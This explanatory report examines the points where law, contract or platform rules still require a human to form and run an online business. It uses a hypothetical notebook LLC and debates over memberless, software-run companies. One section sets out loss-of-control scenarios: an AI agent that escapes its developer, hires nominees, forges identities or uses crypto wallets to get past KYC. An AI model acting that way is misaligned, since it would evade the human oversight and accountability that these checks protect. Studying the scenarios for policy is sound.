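# Human touchpoints still required to operate an online business

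## What a human touchpoint is, and where a small online business meets one

Software can now do most of the daily work of running an online business, including building the product, writing the advertisements, answering customers and keeping the books. But a person still has to sign the document that creates the company, and the bank has to know which human owns the company. A *human touchpoint* is a step that a law, a contract or a platform's rules reserve for a human, or that in practice only a human can complete.

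Most of these steps are older than AI agents. The people who devised them were worried about money laundering, tax evasion and stolen goods. They assumed that a human was behind every business, and that the hard part was identifying that person. Software that can run a business by itself raises the different problem of whether any human is behind it.

### Persons, agents and owners

In law, a "person" can be a human being (a *natural person*) or an entity, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name (a *legal person*). Under the U.S. Code's *Words denoting number, gender, and so forth* (2022), "person" in an act of Congress includes corporations and companies as well as individuals, unless the context indicates otherwise. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* has a longer list that includes partnerships, trusts, estates and governments.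 (A limited liability company, or LLC, is a business entity whose owners do not normally answer for its debts, and Delaware is a popular state for forming one.) So a company can often satisfy a rule that calls for "a person", unless wording like "individual" or "natural person" limits the rule to humans.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an *AI agent* as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little to no human oversight. The actions that matter here are filing forms and making payments. An agent can fill in a form, but neither statutory list of persons includes software, so an agent is neither kind of person and the name on the form has to be somebody else's.

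Banks and payment companies check those names through *know-your-customer* (KYC) procedures. *Identity verification for connected accounts*, from Stripe, which lets businesses take card payments, describes this as collecting information about whoever receives the money and then verifying it. When the customer is a company, the check extends to its *beneficial owners*, the humans who ultimately own or control it, directly or through other entities. For US banks, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* defines these as each individual who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or indirectly, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. That makes between one and five people, or just one when a sole owner manages the company.

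### Five things a rule can require of a human

"This step needs a human" may mean only that the business has to name a real person. For example, every Delaware LLC must appoint a registered agent, a person or firm in the state that accepts legal papers on its behalf. The LLC must give the agent the name, business address and telephone number of a natural person authorized to receive messages, who might do nothing else for the company all year.

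Proving identity is harder, because a name typed into a form doesn't show who typed it. *Identity verification* means checking that the claimed identity is real and belongs to the person presenting it. For European accounts that fail an automatic match, Stripe's *Upcoming requirements updates* recommends a selfie and a photo of an identity document.

A human may also have to consent or sign. A Delaware LLC is formed when an "authorized person" signs a certificate of formation and the state files it. Signing is separate from proving identity. The Delaware Code allows electronic signatures and does not require someone signing as another's agent to show evidence of authority.

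Judgement differs from the other touchpoints because rules tend to assume it without testing for it. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires nearly every business that applies for a tax number to name a *responsible party*. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) describe this as the person who, as a practical matter, can control, manage or direct the entity and its funds. The form does not distinguish an owner who runs the company from one who approves every proposal from an agent without reading it.

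Last, a human may have to be answerable afterwards. Signing a Delaware certificate counts as swearing, under penalties of perjury, that the facts in it are true to the best of the signer's knowledge. Software cannot fill this role. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against financial secrecy, argues in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) that deterrence depends on the likelihood of getting caught and the harshness of the penalty, and that neither deters an AI agent. A court can still seize the company's money, but a company with an empty account has little to lose, and Knobel worries about agents creating hundreds of such companies.

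In practice, a touchpoint can secure some of these five requirements without the others. An agent can type a name or click "accept" in a second, and with more trouble it might produce a convincing fake document, but it cannot go to prison. The protection a touchpoint gives therefore depends heavily on which requirements it secures, and a step that looks strict may secure only a name.

### Law, contract and habit

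It also matters who made a step require a human. Until April 2026, setting up hosting for a new website generally required a human to open an account, enter card details and copy an access key from one screen to another. Then Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and registers domain names, announced that an agent could do all of this for a user who had signed in to Stripe. The steps had required a human because the web pages were designed for humans, and engineers removed that requirement with a new design, without any change in the law.

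After the redesign, the human must still accept Cloudflare's terms of service. An identity check also remains, but Stripe now confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare. Stripe caps the agent's spending at $100 a month with any one provider unless the user raises the limit.

Terms of service are a private contract, so the requirements they set are more durable than habit, but the company that wrote them can change them. Such a change can take about a year. When Stripe tightened its European checks, it published the first technical changes in October 2025, began applying the new rules to company accounts in May 2026, and set deadlines for existing accounts between July and October. It is also hard for an outsider to tell whether a requirement comes from contract or law. In *Business Rep/Owner Tax ID requirements for US Companies*, Stripe attributes its checks on the individuals behind every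 US account to "our regulators and financial partners". A rival processor that found more lenient partners could drop whatever part of those checks comes from Stripe's partners, but not the part that comes from regulators.

Law is the most durable of the three. Even if the IRS rebuilt its website, the responsible party would still have to be a natural person. But "law" includes both statutes, which only a legislature can change, and the regulations agencies write under them, which can change quickly. The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the financial-crime unit of the US Treasury. Harbor Compliance's *Beneficial Ownership Reporting Guide* explains that in March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting every entity created in the United States, though the statute has not been repealed.

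Legislatures can also change their minds. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) propose a new kind of company whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs the company leading the project, so neither is neutral. They propose a supervised 30-month trial that excludes banking. The new company would still have a single member responsible for ensuring it has enough capital, though that member could be an entity rather than a person.

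### One small company's first year

A hypothetical LLC with one owner sells 1,000 printed notebooks a year at $25 through an online marketplace, for $25,000 in revenue. It also sells 1,500 software licences a year at $20 by card on its own website, for another $30,000, and publishes a phone app. The owner forms the LLC in Delaware in January, sales run at an even pace from the start, and an AI agent does as much of the work as it is allowed to do.

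1. The owner signs the certificate of formation, appoints a registered agent and names a human contact, most likely themselves.
2. The company applies to the IRS for an employer identification number, the tax number that banks and marketplaces will want to see, and the owner goes down as responsible party with their own social security number. The IRS issues one such number per responsible party per day. An ordinary owner will never notice this limit, but anyone setting up companies in bulk behind a single name would.
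3. To open a bank account, an individual certifies who the beneficial owners are, and the bank verifies them.
4. The owner accepts the terms of a web host, and the agent does the rest of the work on the site.
5. Before paying out any card takings, a processor such as Stripe collects details of the business, of the person opening the account and of the beneficial owners. Stripe takes the last four digits of the representative's tax number at sign-up and requires the same of every owner once the account has processed $500,000, which for this company is more than 16 years away.
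6. The marketplace opens a seller account, and a federal law, the INFORM Consumers Act, applies once the company has made 200 sales and $5,000 within twelve months. The 200th notebook meets both conditions at once, in about the eleventh week. According to the FTC, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act, the marketplace then has ten days to collect the seller's bank, tax and contact details and ten more to verify them. A company can supply an official business document in place of a human's ID. At $20,000, which is the 800th notebook, the marketplace must also show buyers the seller's name, address and contact details.
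7. To publish the app, the owner enrols as a developer with Apple or Google, and each of them checks who is behind the account.
8. Sooner or later a customer disputes a card payment. Software can write the reply, but the company bears the loss if the reply fails.
9. After the year ends, the profit goes on the owner's personal tax return, because the IRS by default treats a one-member LLC as part of its owner. The owner signs the return.

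Some duties have no fixed date. The company must notify the IRS within 60 days if somebody else takes control of it, and the marketplace must have the seller certify its details at least once a year.

None of these steps takes much work. The IRS estimates that learning about, preparing and sending the tax-number form takes 2 hours 43 minutes, excluding record-keeping. Several other steps involve giving the same few facts to another firm. One person can do all of the steps, and most of them come in the first weeks.

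### Why the same steps matter for AI risk

An AI system trying to make money without permission would also face the touchpoints on this list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It notes that experts disagree about how likely this is. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines how outsiders might detect such a system from public information. It describes an agent that escapes its developer and accumulates computing power, labour and finance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, analysed a similar threat model in 2024. Andon Labs has tested agents on running real businesses with permission.

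A system in that position might steal money, and the human touchpoints of a legitimate business would then hardly slow it down. They matter if it tries to earn money, or to hold and spend the money it gets through ordinary banks and suppliers. How much they matter then depends on which human, if any, is involved at each step.

Often a willing human is involved and knows what is going on. Meow, a business-banking company, sells to this kind of customer. Writing for the company, Arvanaghi (2026) says in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that an agent can form an LLC, open its bank account, issue a card and send a first invoice in a single conversation. By default the agent cannot move money on its own, and the customer sets the limits. This is a vendor describing its own product, but the description is unsurprising. The agent does the typing, and the human supplies identity and consent,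 which is only a chore for someone who is willing.

The human at a touchpoint may be nominal or deceived. A *nominee* lends their name to a role while someone else makes the decisions. The IRS bars nominees from applying for a tax number because they have little or no control over the entity's assets. A bank, however, may rely on what a company tells it about its owners unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the information. Knobel's ACAMS Today article raises the possibility of an agent hiring a nominee remotely. A person could also sign up in good faith, believing that they work for an ordinary start-up. In either case, the identity check succeeds because the passport and face are real, but the person exercises no judgement and may be blamed for decisions they didn't make.

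An agent with no human behind it would have to pass off an invented or stolen identity as real, or use only services that don't check identity. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had the second option in mind in March 2026. According to FinTech Weekly's *AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts*, he argued that agents cannot pass a bank's identity check, while a crypto wallet needs only a private key. Coinbase sells wallets for agents, so this is partly a sales pitch, but he is right about wallets. A wallet would let an agent hold and spend money, but it would not get the notebook company a tax number or a seller account.

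Some situations fall between these cases. Knobel imagines an agent whose user tells it to design the most appealing shoe, and the agent decides to sell shoes to find out whether it has succeeded. The user gave the instruction but never agreed to start a company. In such cases it is more useful to ask who is present at the touchpoint than who typed the first instruction. The agent has a willing human if it goes back to the user and the user knowingly agrees to own a shoe business, but not if it forges a passport instead.

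## Founder, director and owner: which of them must be a human

"Founder", as the owner of the notebook company would probably call themselves, has little meaning in company law. The law divides the founder's job into several roles with different rules, and a company, rather than a human, can fill most of them.

### The roles, and which of them a company can fill

An *incorporator* signs and files the certificate that creates a corporation, a company whose shareholders elect a board. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, any person, partnership, association or corporation can be an incorporator, wherever they live or are based. If the incorporator's role ends when the state files the certificate, the certificate must name the first directors. Otherwise, the incorporator can appoint them afterwards.

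A *director* sits on the board, which manages the corporation or oversees the people who do. In a Delaware corporation, every director must be a natural person. *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC* lists the same rule for California and Nevada, and Nevada also sets a minimum age of 18.

One director is enough, though, and has few day-to-day duties under the Delaware Code. A sole director can approve decisions electronically without holding a meeting, and can give a consent that takes effect up to 60 days later. The Code protects directors who rely in good faith on the corporation's records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. An AI agent is none of these people, so a director who approved its proposals without scrutiny could not count on that protection.

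Some scholars would drop the rule that only humans can be directors. In a 2017 post for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law, a collaborator of Todd Henderson of the Chicago Law School argued that the rule prevents a valuable experiment with "board service providers", firms that would serve as a company's entire board. Although the proposal did not concern AI, such a firm could let software do as much of the work as it chose, and no individual would hold the office of director.

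An LLC has no board unless its owners, called *members*, want one. It can appoint *managers* to run it. The Delaware Code defines both members and managers as a "person", a term that includes LLCs and nominees, so another LLC can be either or both.

The *registered agent*, who accepts legal papers, can be a Delaware resident, another company or the LLC itself, but cannot do the job entirely online or by forwarding mail. A firm that serves more than 50 entities must also keep a human officer, director or managing agent generally present at its Delaware office during business hours. That person works for the agent, and one is enough no matter how many companies the agent serves.

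Only the *beneficial owner* is human by definition, but a company may have no human with a large stake. If five people own 20% each, none of them reaches the 25% threshold that US banks use, so the bank identifies only the individual who runs the company.

### Directors outside the United States

Before 2006 a British company could fill its board entirely with other companies. The *Companies Act 2006* now requires at least one director who is a natural person, and human directors must be at least 16. A company can still be a director, but not the only one. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban corporate directors, with exceptions for ministers to define. Ministers have so far brought the ban into force only "for specified purposes", and the older rule still applies.

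Singapore and Ireland also have residence rules for directors, which put somebody within reach of the local courts. Singapore's Companies Act requires every director to be a human adult and at least one to be ordinarily resident in Singapore. A founder abroad who knows nobody there will usually hire a nominee as the local director. Ireland's Companies Act 2014 also bars companies from serving as directors, and it requires at least one director to live in the European Economic Area. An Irish company without such a director can instead buy a €25,000 bond, which covers certain unpaid fines and penalties.

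In Germany, the managing director of a GmbH, the standard private company, must be a natural person with full legal capacity. The founders must also appear before a notary, a legal professional who checks their identity. Since August 2022, founders of many companies have been able to do this by video. Estonia's e-Residency programme instead issues foreigners a digital ID card after a background check, and they can use it to sign company documents from anywhere. The signature shows that someone used the card and its codes, but not that this person was the cardholder.

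A 2019 European Union directive requires member states to let founders form at least some kinds of limited company entirely online. Founders still have to prove who they are, and authorities can ask them to appear in person if they suspect a false identity.

| Company | Can a company be a director or manager? | Other rule about humans |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | No | One human director is enough, living anywhere |
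| Delaware LLC | Yes, and it can be the only one | The registered agent must have a human contact |
| United Kingdom | Yes, alongside at least one human | Human directors must verify their identity |
| Singapore | No | One director must be ordinarily resident there |
| Ireland | No | One director must live in the European Economic Area, or the company needs a bond |
| Germany (GmbH) | No | Founders go before a notary, in person or by video |
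| Estonia (private limited company) | No | Foreign founders can sign with a state-issued digital identity |

The Delaware LLC is the only form that needs no human owner or manager. The notebook owner chose it because it is simple.

### The British identity check

A rule that directors must be human achieves little unless someone checks that they exist. Companies House, the UK's company registrar, began checking on 18 November 2025. Since then, directors have had to verify their identities before a new company can be registered or an existing one can appoint them. *People with significant control*, roughly the British term for beneficial owners, must verify theirs within 14 days of the company's formation.

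Existing directors had to verify their identity by the time their company filed its next confirmation statement, an annual update to the register, which gave them up to a year. An existing controller who was also a director then had 14 more days to link their identity to that second role. Controllers who were not directors had to verify within the first 14 days of their birth month, according to the law firm CMS in *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*.

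Most people can verify their identity with the government's free sign-in service, GOV.UK One Login. Its app accepts a biometric passport from any country, or one of several British documents such as a driving licence. This takes less than two and a half minutes on average, according to Companies House's *Making identity verification simple secure and trusted* (2025). UK residents without suitable photo ID may be able to use bank details, a National Insurance number and some security questions, which test their knowledge rather than their appearance. People can also enter their photo ID details online and then go to a post office, where, according to Companies House, staff photograph them and scan the document. The result usually arrives within a day.

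The other route goes through an authorised agent, such as an accountant or solicitor under anti-money-laundering supervision. Under Companies House guidance, the agent can check documents in person or remotely, using trained staff or software. Either way, the agent must match the applicant's face to the photo in the documents and keep the evidence for seven years. If the first set of documents doesn't confirm where the applicant has lived for the past year, the agent should ask for more to lower the risk of accepting an invented identity. The agent can use a commercial checking service but remains responsible for the decision.

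Anyone who passes verification receives a personal code, which they use to link their identity to each role they hold. Most people verify only once. Companies House accepts that directors may need to share the code with people they trust to file for them. A verified director could also give the code to an AI agent, which could then file for them. Companies House plans to extend verification to people who file documents, corporate directors and the officers of companies that control other companies, but it has not yet done so.

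About 90% of live companies had complied by November 2026, after the first year, and people had verified their identities for more than 12 million appointments, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). (One person can hold several appointments.) The checks also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. These figures measure compliance and improvements to the records, but not how many criminals gave up on British companies or how many verified directors are lending their names to somebody else. Companies House does warn people, on the page where they start the check, not to sell or give away their identity, because criminals could borrow in their name and leave them legally responsible.

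Enforcement has been mild. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports its first three convictions, at a London magistrates' court on 16 September. Two of the directors had signed company accounts while unverified, and the court fined them £166 and £80. The third had verified his own identity but let an unverified fellow director continue in the role. He received the largest fine, £307, and owed £515 including costs and a surcharge. All three were also convicted over late confirmation statements.

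An unverified director's decisions remain valid. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, the only consequence of acting while unverified is the offence itself, so a supplier who signs a contract with such a director can still hold the company to it. This protects outsiders, but it makes the check mainly a barrier to registration. An AI agent with no human behind it would have to pass the check with a false or borrowed identity before the company existed, but fines of this size would have little effect on it afterwards.

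### The American reversal

While Britain was introducing its check, the United States was dismantling its nearest equivalent, the beneficial ownership reports required by the Corporate Transparency Act. Congress passed the act in January 2021 over President Trump's veto. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, the act was meant to combat money laundering, terrorist financing and tax fraud committed through anonymous shell companies. Reporting began in January 2024, and court orders suspended and then reinstated the requirement before FinCEN exempted domestic companies in March 2025.

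On 11 August 2026 FinCEN made that exemption permanent. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz) reports that the original rule covered about 32 million companies and that about 20,000 are still covered. The remaining companies were formed abroad and have registered to do business in a US state, and they report only their non-American owners.

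The exemption depends on where the company was formed, not where its owner lives. A foreigner who owns a Delaware LLC therefore has nothing to report either, which is a large gap in a rule that supposedly still covers foreign ownership.

FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have already reported. It plans to search the database once, using documents such as US passports and driver's licences to identify whose data to remove. It will keep any information about Americans in filings made after 10 February 2027.

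The two governments justified their choices differently. Companies House wanted more assurance about who sets up, runs and controls companies, and argued that a trustworthy register helps legitimate businesses. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent called reporting a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners" and said that ending it would not compromise national security. The law allows such an exemption only if the Secretary finds that collecting the data would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful against crime, which is a strong finding to make about nearly every company in the country. The paperwork was a burden, but the case for the database rested on the small minority of owners who break the law.

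In December 2025 a federal appeals court held that Congress had the power to pass the act, and the losing side has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Several states have separately challenged the August rule. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they have asked the court to halt the deletion, and domestic reporting could return if they win. The deletion would be harder to reverse than the exemption, because companies would have to file everything again.

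Banks must still ask who owns a company when it opens an account. For domestic companies, this means that private firms do much of the work of identifying the human owners.

### Forming a company through Stripe Atlas

Many founders never deal with Delaware directly. They fill in one application with Stripe Atlas, which forms the company, appoints its registered agent and obtains its tax number. Carey's *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025*, written for Stripe, reports 23,000 companies that year, with founders in 169 countries. Atlas now forms one in five Delaware C corporations, the type that investors usually prefer, and 44% of its start-ups are based outside the United States. A founder can have a company and a bank account within two business days.

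In its terms for Atlas, Stripe (2025) asks for more humans than Delaware does. Every founder must be at least 18. Stripe collects personal information about each director, officer and equity owner, and if the new company will have a parent company, it also asks for the parent's tax number and founding documents. The founders and their company are liable together for any breach of the terms. Stripe can refuse an applicant for any reason, and it can close an account if the holder doesn't supply what it needs to verify their identity.

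The founder consents once, when applying, and has very little left to do after Stripe approves the application. Atlas automatically applies the founder's signature to the formation documents. Stripe or someone it designates may act as the incorporator, or as the "authorized person" who signs for an LLC, and then formally appoint the directors or managers the founder chose.

So an AI agent with a willing adult founder could easily use Atlas. An agent without one would have to invent an adult and make false statements to Stripe, whose main business, payments, depends on knowing its customers. It could instead file with Delaware through a firm that asks for less information, because these requirements come from Stripe's contract and its duties as a financial company, and Delaware's formation law has no equivalent.

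### An LLC owned by an LLC

Suppose the notebook owner forms Holding LLC, then makes it the only member of Notebook LLC. This arrangement is common and lawful, and owners often use it to shield one business from another's debts. Someone looking for the human behind Notebook LLC could check several places.

The Delaware Code requires an LLC's public certificate to give its name, registered office and registered agent, but not its members or managers, so the certificate doesn't help much in identifying who owns or runs the company. Somebody has to sign it, but that could be an employee of the firm that handled the formation.

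Under the Delaware Code, Notebook LLC must also keep a current record of the name and address of every member and manager, but it does not have to file this record with the state. The record would list "Holding LLC" as the sole member. Holding's own record might list the owner or a third LLC.

Each LLC must give its registered agent the name of a human contact. If the contact asks, the LLC must also identify a human who has access to the record of members. An agent without a current contact can resign, and if the LLC doesn't appoint a new agent within 30 days, Delaware cancels the LLC's certificate. Agents must also follow state regulations on verifying contacts' identities. But the contact can be an employee or a "designated agent" with no stake in the business, and the Code doesn't prevent one person from serving as the contact for every company in the chain.

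FinCEN's database would have identified the humans behind the company, because each company had to report who ultimately owned or controlled it, however many LLCs stood in between. That requirement has been rolled back, and Delaware itself requires only a signature and a contact for Notebook LLC. Neither the signer nor the contact has to own or control the company. Leaving out the human in control becomes much harder when the company applies for a tax number or opens a bank account.

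The chain of ownership normally ends with a human, even if no public document names them. Some legal scholars have asked whether it could instead end with a company that has no members.

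## Whether a company can exist with no human behind it

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law already allows a company with no members, run entirely by software. He has made this case since 2014. In his scheme, the legal person is the company rather than the software, and the company's governing contract commits it to doing whatever the software decides. The company could then sign contracts, own property and go to court, which is most of what a business needs from the law.

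### Bayern's four steps under Delaware law

Suppose the notebook owner tried this with Notebook LLC, ignoring Holding LLC for now.

1. The owner forms the LLC and becomes its only member. Nobody disputes this step today, although Bayern notes that lawyers once regarded one-owner companies as a loophole.
2. The owner adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, which says that the company will act as a particular software system determines. Delaware's stated policy is to give such agreements as much effect as possible.
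3. The owner transfers the software, and any hardware it runs on, to the company. An LLC can own both.
4. The owner withdraws, and the company carries on with no members.

One objection to the second step is that an agreement to follow an algorithm may be too vague to enforce, a possibility Bayern draws from the work of his colleague Lauren Scholz. He replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts and that the drafter can be as precise as necessary. His reply seems right, provided a court can verify what the software decided.

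The fourth step is much less certain. Under the Delaware Code, an LLC dissolves "at any time there are no members" unless one of two things happens within 90 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement sets. The last member's personal representative, such as an executor, can agree to continue the company and bring in a member, or a new member can join under a clause in the operating agreement for that situation.

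The Code gives no maximum for that period, so the owner could set it at 100 years in the agreement. But both exceptions require somebody to join eventually, with effect from the day the last member left, so the agreement apparently can't remove the need for a new member. If nobody joined by the deadline, a court could conclude that the company had dissolved a century earlier.

Bayern's argument works better under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adapted. The act dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members, and Utah Code's *Events causing dissolution* (2024) has the same rule. The act's drafters described this rule as a default, which Bayern takes to mean that an operating agreement can remove the deadline. Bayern (2021), in *In the Company of Robots*, still maintained that the technique works under existing law.

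### Scherer's objections

The main reply to Bayern is Matthew Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). As Bayern reports it, Scherer relies heavily on definitions. New York, for instance, defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member would stop being an LLC. Scherer also thinks courts would reject Bayern's reading as absurd, even if it fits the statutes' literal wording.

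Bayern answers that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute allows an LLC to survive for a time without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members, and has no default deadline for replacing the last member to leave. The model law also permits "shelf" companies, formed in advance and left unused until needed.

So legislators have clearly thought about memberless companies, and the argument from definitions looks weak. The argument from absurdity is better. A shelf company is meant to gain a member later, while Bayern's company is designed never to have one again, so rules written for shelf companies are weak evidence that the law permits Bayern's. Bayern accepts that the two differ, but says that Scherer's technical arguments would rule out both.

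A court might not get the chance to decide whether a company can exist with no human behind it. Bayern imagines a robot-run LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and sue. It isn't clear what wrong they have suffered, or who should get the house if they win. Under the Delaware Code, only a member or manager can ask a court to dissolve an LLC on the ground that it can no longer carry on business as its agreement requires, and this LLC has no members or managers.

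If Notebook LLC had already dissolved for lack of members, there might be nobody left with the authority to wind it up. Delaware doesn't collect the names of an LLC's members, so the state might not notice, and the company could go on selling notebooks for years after it had legally dissolved.

A company with no human behind it could still be sued over an ordinary claim, and it would lose by default if it ignored the lawsuit. Bayern suggests that the founder could retain a lawyer in advance, with authority only to defend the company. The company would also need a human contact for its registered agent. It would depend on both people, though neither would control it.

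### Companies with members but no human in control

Bayern has two other designs that avoid the missing-member problem. In one, two LLCs own each other. Holding LLC is already the only member of Notebook LLC. If Notebook LLC became a member of Holding LLC and the human owner then withdrew, each company would have one member, so Delaware's rule on memberless companies would not apply. Delaware corporations generally can't vote shares held in such a loop, but LLC statutes typically have no equivalent ban. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, doubts the memberless LLC but accepts this version, calling the pair a "dyad" in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018).

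The other design has many human members, but they cannot make new decisions. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join an LLC whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision. He would also pay 20 of them to vote no every time, though 11 would be enough to block any decision. In a 2019 post for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law, he asks whether this company really differs from one with no members.

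Whether an LLC has a human member hardly matters for holding somebody to account. A rule requiring every LLC to have one would prohibit a pair of LLCs that own each other, but not an LLC with 1,000 human members who have no power. The dispute over memberless LLCs is therefore less important than it first appears, because a founder who wants to leave software in charge can use other designs.

### LoPucki on competition between jurisdictions

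LoPucki calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if software makes its decisions without human participation and the software's creator can no longer modify it. Some founders might want one for philanthropy, because software could follow a donor's instructions more faithfully than a charity does. But LoPucki expects such companies to have their greatest advantage in crime, because software is hard to catch and impossible to punish. A company also gives the software an identity, so customers and suppliers need never know they are dealing with software.

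A ban in one place might achieve little. Founders can form a company in one jurisdiction and trade in almost any other, while the law where it was formed still governs its internal affairs. They can also move an existing company somewhere more lenient. Governments have a reason to be lenient because they earn fees from companies, which made up 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. LoPucki concludes that competition for this business makes it virtually impossible for any government to regulate the control of companies by algorithms.

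Events since 2018 only partly support LoPucki's argument. LoPucki expected Congress to reject a bill making companies identify the humans who control them. Congress passed one in 2021, but the Treasury has since exempted every company formed in the United States, so the result so far is the one LoPucki expected. Britain, however, has introduced identity checks for directors even though founders could incorporate elsewhere. Delaware's proposed AI-managed company looks like the kind of product LoPucki feared, although it would still have a member responsible for its capital.

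Bayern agrees that one permissive state would be enough, but is less alarmed. He notes that even a company with no human inside it is subject to outside law, and that governments can regulate, sue or dissolve it. He would rather the law address any harm such companies do than their form. This is a good answer for a company with property to lose, such as a house or a warehouse, but a poor one for the criminal companies that worry LoPucki, because they could be cheap to abandon and replace.

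### State laws against AI personhood

At least nine states have tried to settle the matter by introducing or enacting laws that deny AI consciousness, personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho acted in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) explains that the Idaho and Utah statutes forbid courts, agencies and lawmakers to recognise AI, animals or nature as legal persons.

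Tennessee followed in April 2026, and the state's code now excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software and machines from the definition of "person", according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed its own bill 94 to 2 in March, but PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) lists no further steps after the bill reached the Senate's agenda in April. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) later named Oklahoma among the Republican-led states that had held back on regulating AI.

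These laws barely affect Bayern's technique, because the LLC, not the software, is the person in his scheme. Utah can deny personhood to AI and still allow an LLC to go 90 days without a member without contradiction. Tennessee's sponsors were also concerned with who holds office in a company. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) criticizes companies for appointing AI-powered robots as chief executives. But a definition of "person" that excludes software keeps it out of an office only if another rule reserves that office for a person.

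The Ohio General Assembly's more ambitious *H. B. No. 469* would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director, manager "or similar role" in any legal entity. Under the bill, AI could not own or control property, including financial accounts, and its owner or user would be responsible for any harm it caused. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* would also bar AI from company office.

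Bayern's operating agreement could avoid the word "manager", but software that makes every decision would probably count as filling a similar role. The Ohio bill's weakness is in how it assigns responsibility, because it defines an AI system's "owner" to include corporations and other entities as well as humans. In Bayern's scheme the LLC owns the software, so the LLC would be responsible for itself. The bill does provide a way to pursue a parent company or "key stakeholders" if somebody deliberately underfunded an AI shell company to avoid paying damages. It is unclear whether this would apply to a founder who has already withdrawn.

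The Ohio House of Representatives lists three committee hearings for *House Bill 469*, the last in November 2025, and The Regulatory Review still described the bill as pending in June 2026.

Reyes (2021) describes how several states changed their business law to accommodate businesses run entirely through code. These laws mostly concern decentralised organisations, whose members pool money and vote through shared software. They make it harder to call management by software absurd, but an organisation with voting members still has humans behind it.

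### Knobel's minimum human

In ACAMS Today, Andres Knobel proposes requiring every company to have at least one verified human, who would be liable if no other human was involved or if the others were only remotely connected to what happened. Officials would check this person when the company was formed and again whenever its ownership changed. Without the second check, an AI agent could buy a company that a human had already set up. The rule would also address companies that own each other, a problem that Knobel notes is older than AI.

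Knobel suggests several ways to make the rule stricter. A country could require the human to live there, or have a licensed professional confirm that the human exists. Because AI can now produce convincing video, he would suspend remote company formation until fakes can be reliably detected. In the meantime, someone would have to show up in person, perhaps at a bank or a police station.

He expects little red tape if the human lives in the country, which is true but doesn't help a founder who lives elsewhere. If the foreign share of the companies Stripe Atlas formed in 2025 was the same as for its start-ups overall, about 10,000 of them would have needed someone to travel or a local person to stand in. European Union countries would also have to change the directive that obliges them to offer online formation.

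Many remote founders would presumably hire a nominee, as they already do in Singapore. They would be paying for a name, and the nominee would exercise no judgement. Personal liability might make nominees more careful about whom they worked for, but it would also raise their fees, including for honest founders.

A cheaper version would keep remote formation and verify people through an app, as Britain does. It would protect less well against forgery, and the liable person might live where local courts could not easily reach them. It would still link each company to a real, named person, with little burden on founders abroad. Repeating the check at each change of ownership would be harder in Delaware because the state would first have to find out who owns its LLCs.

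### What a valid company still lacks

Even if Bayern is entirely right, Notebook LLC would have little more than a legal existence. LoPucki expects a company run by software to hire people to open its bank accounts and appear in court. Hiring someone to appear in court is easy enough, but dealing with the bank and the tax authority is harder because both ask which human is in charge.

An employee who only carries out the software's decisions would not qualify. The company could give that employee real authority, but then a human would be running it. Without that authority, the employee would have to make a false statement to the bank or the IRS and could be punished for it.

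Bayern's examples include a cloud storage broker that takes payment in cryptocurrency. Such a company could perhaps operate without a bank, but one that sells notebooks through a marketplace and software by card could not.

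## The account holder: business bank accounts and the firms between customer and bank

Before Notebook LLC can use a US bank account, the bank has to verify that the company exists and identify the people who own and run it. The customer identification rule covers the company, and FinCEN's 2016 due diligence rule covers the people.

### What the bank has to find out

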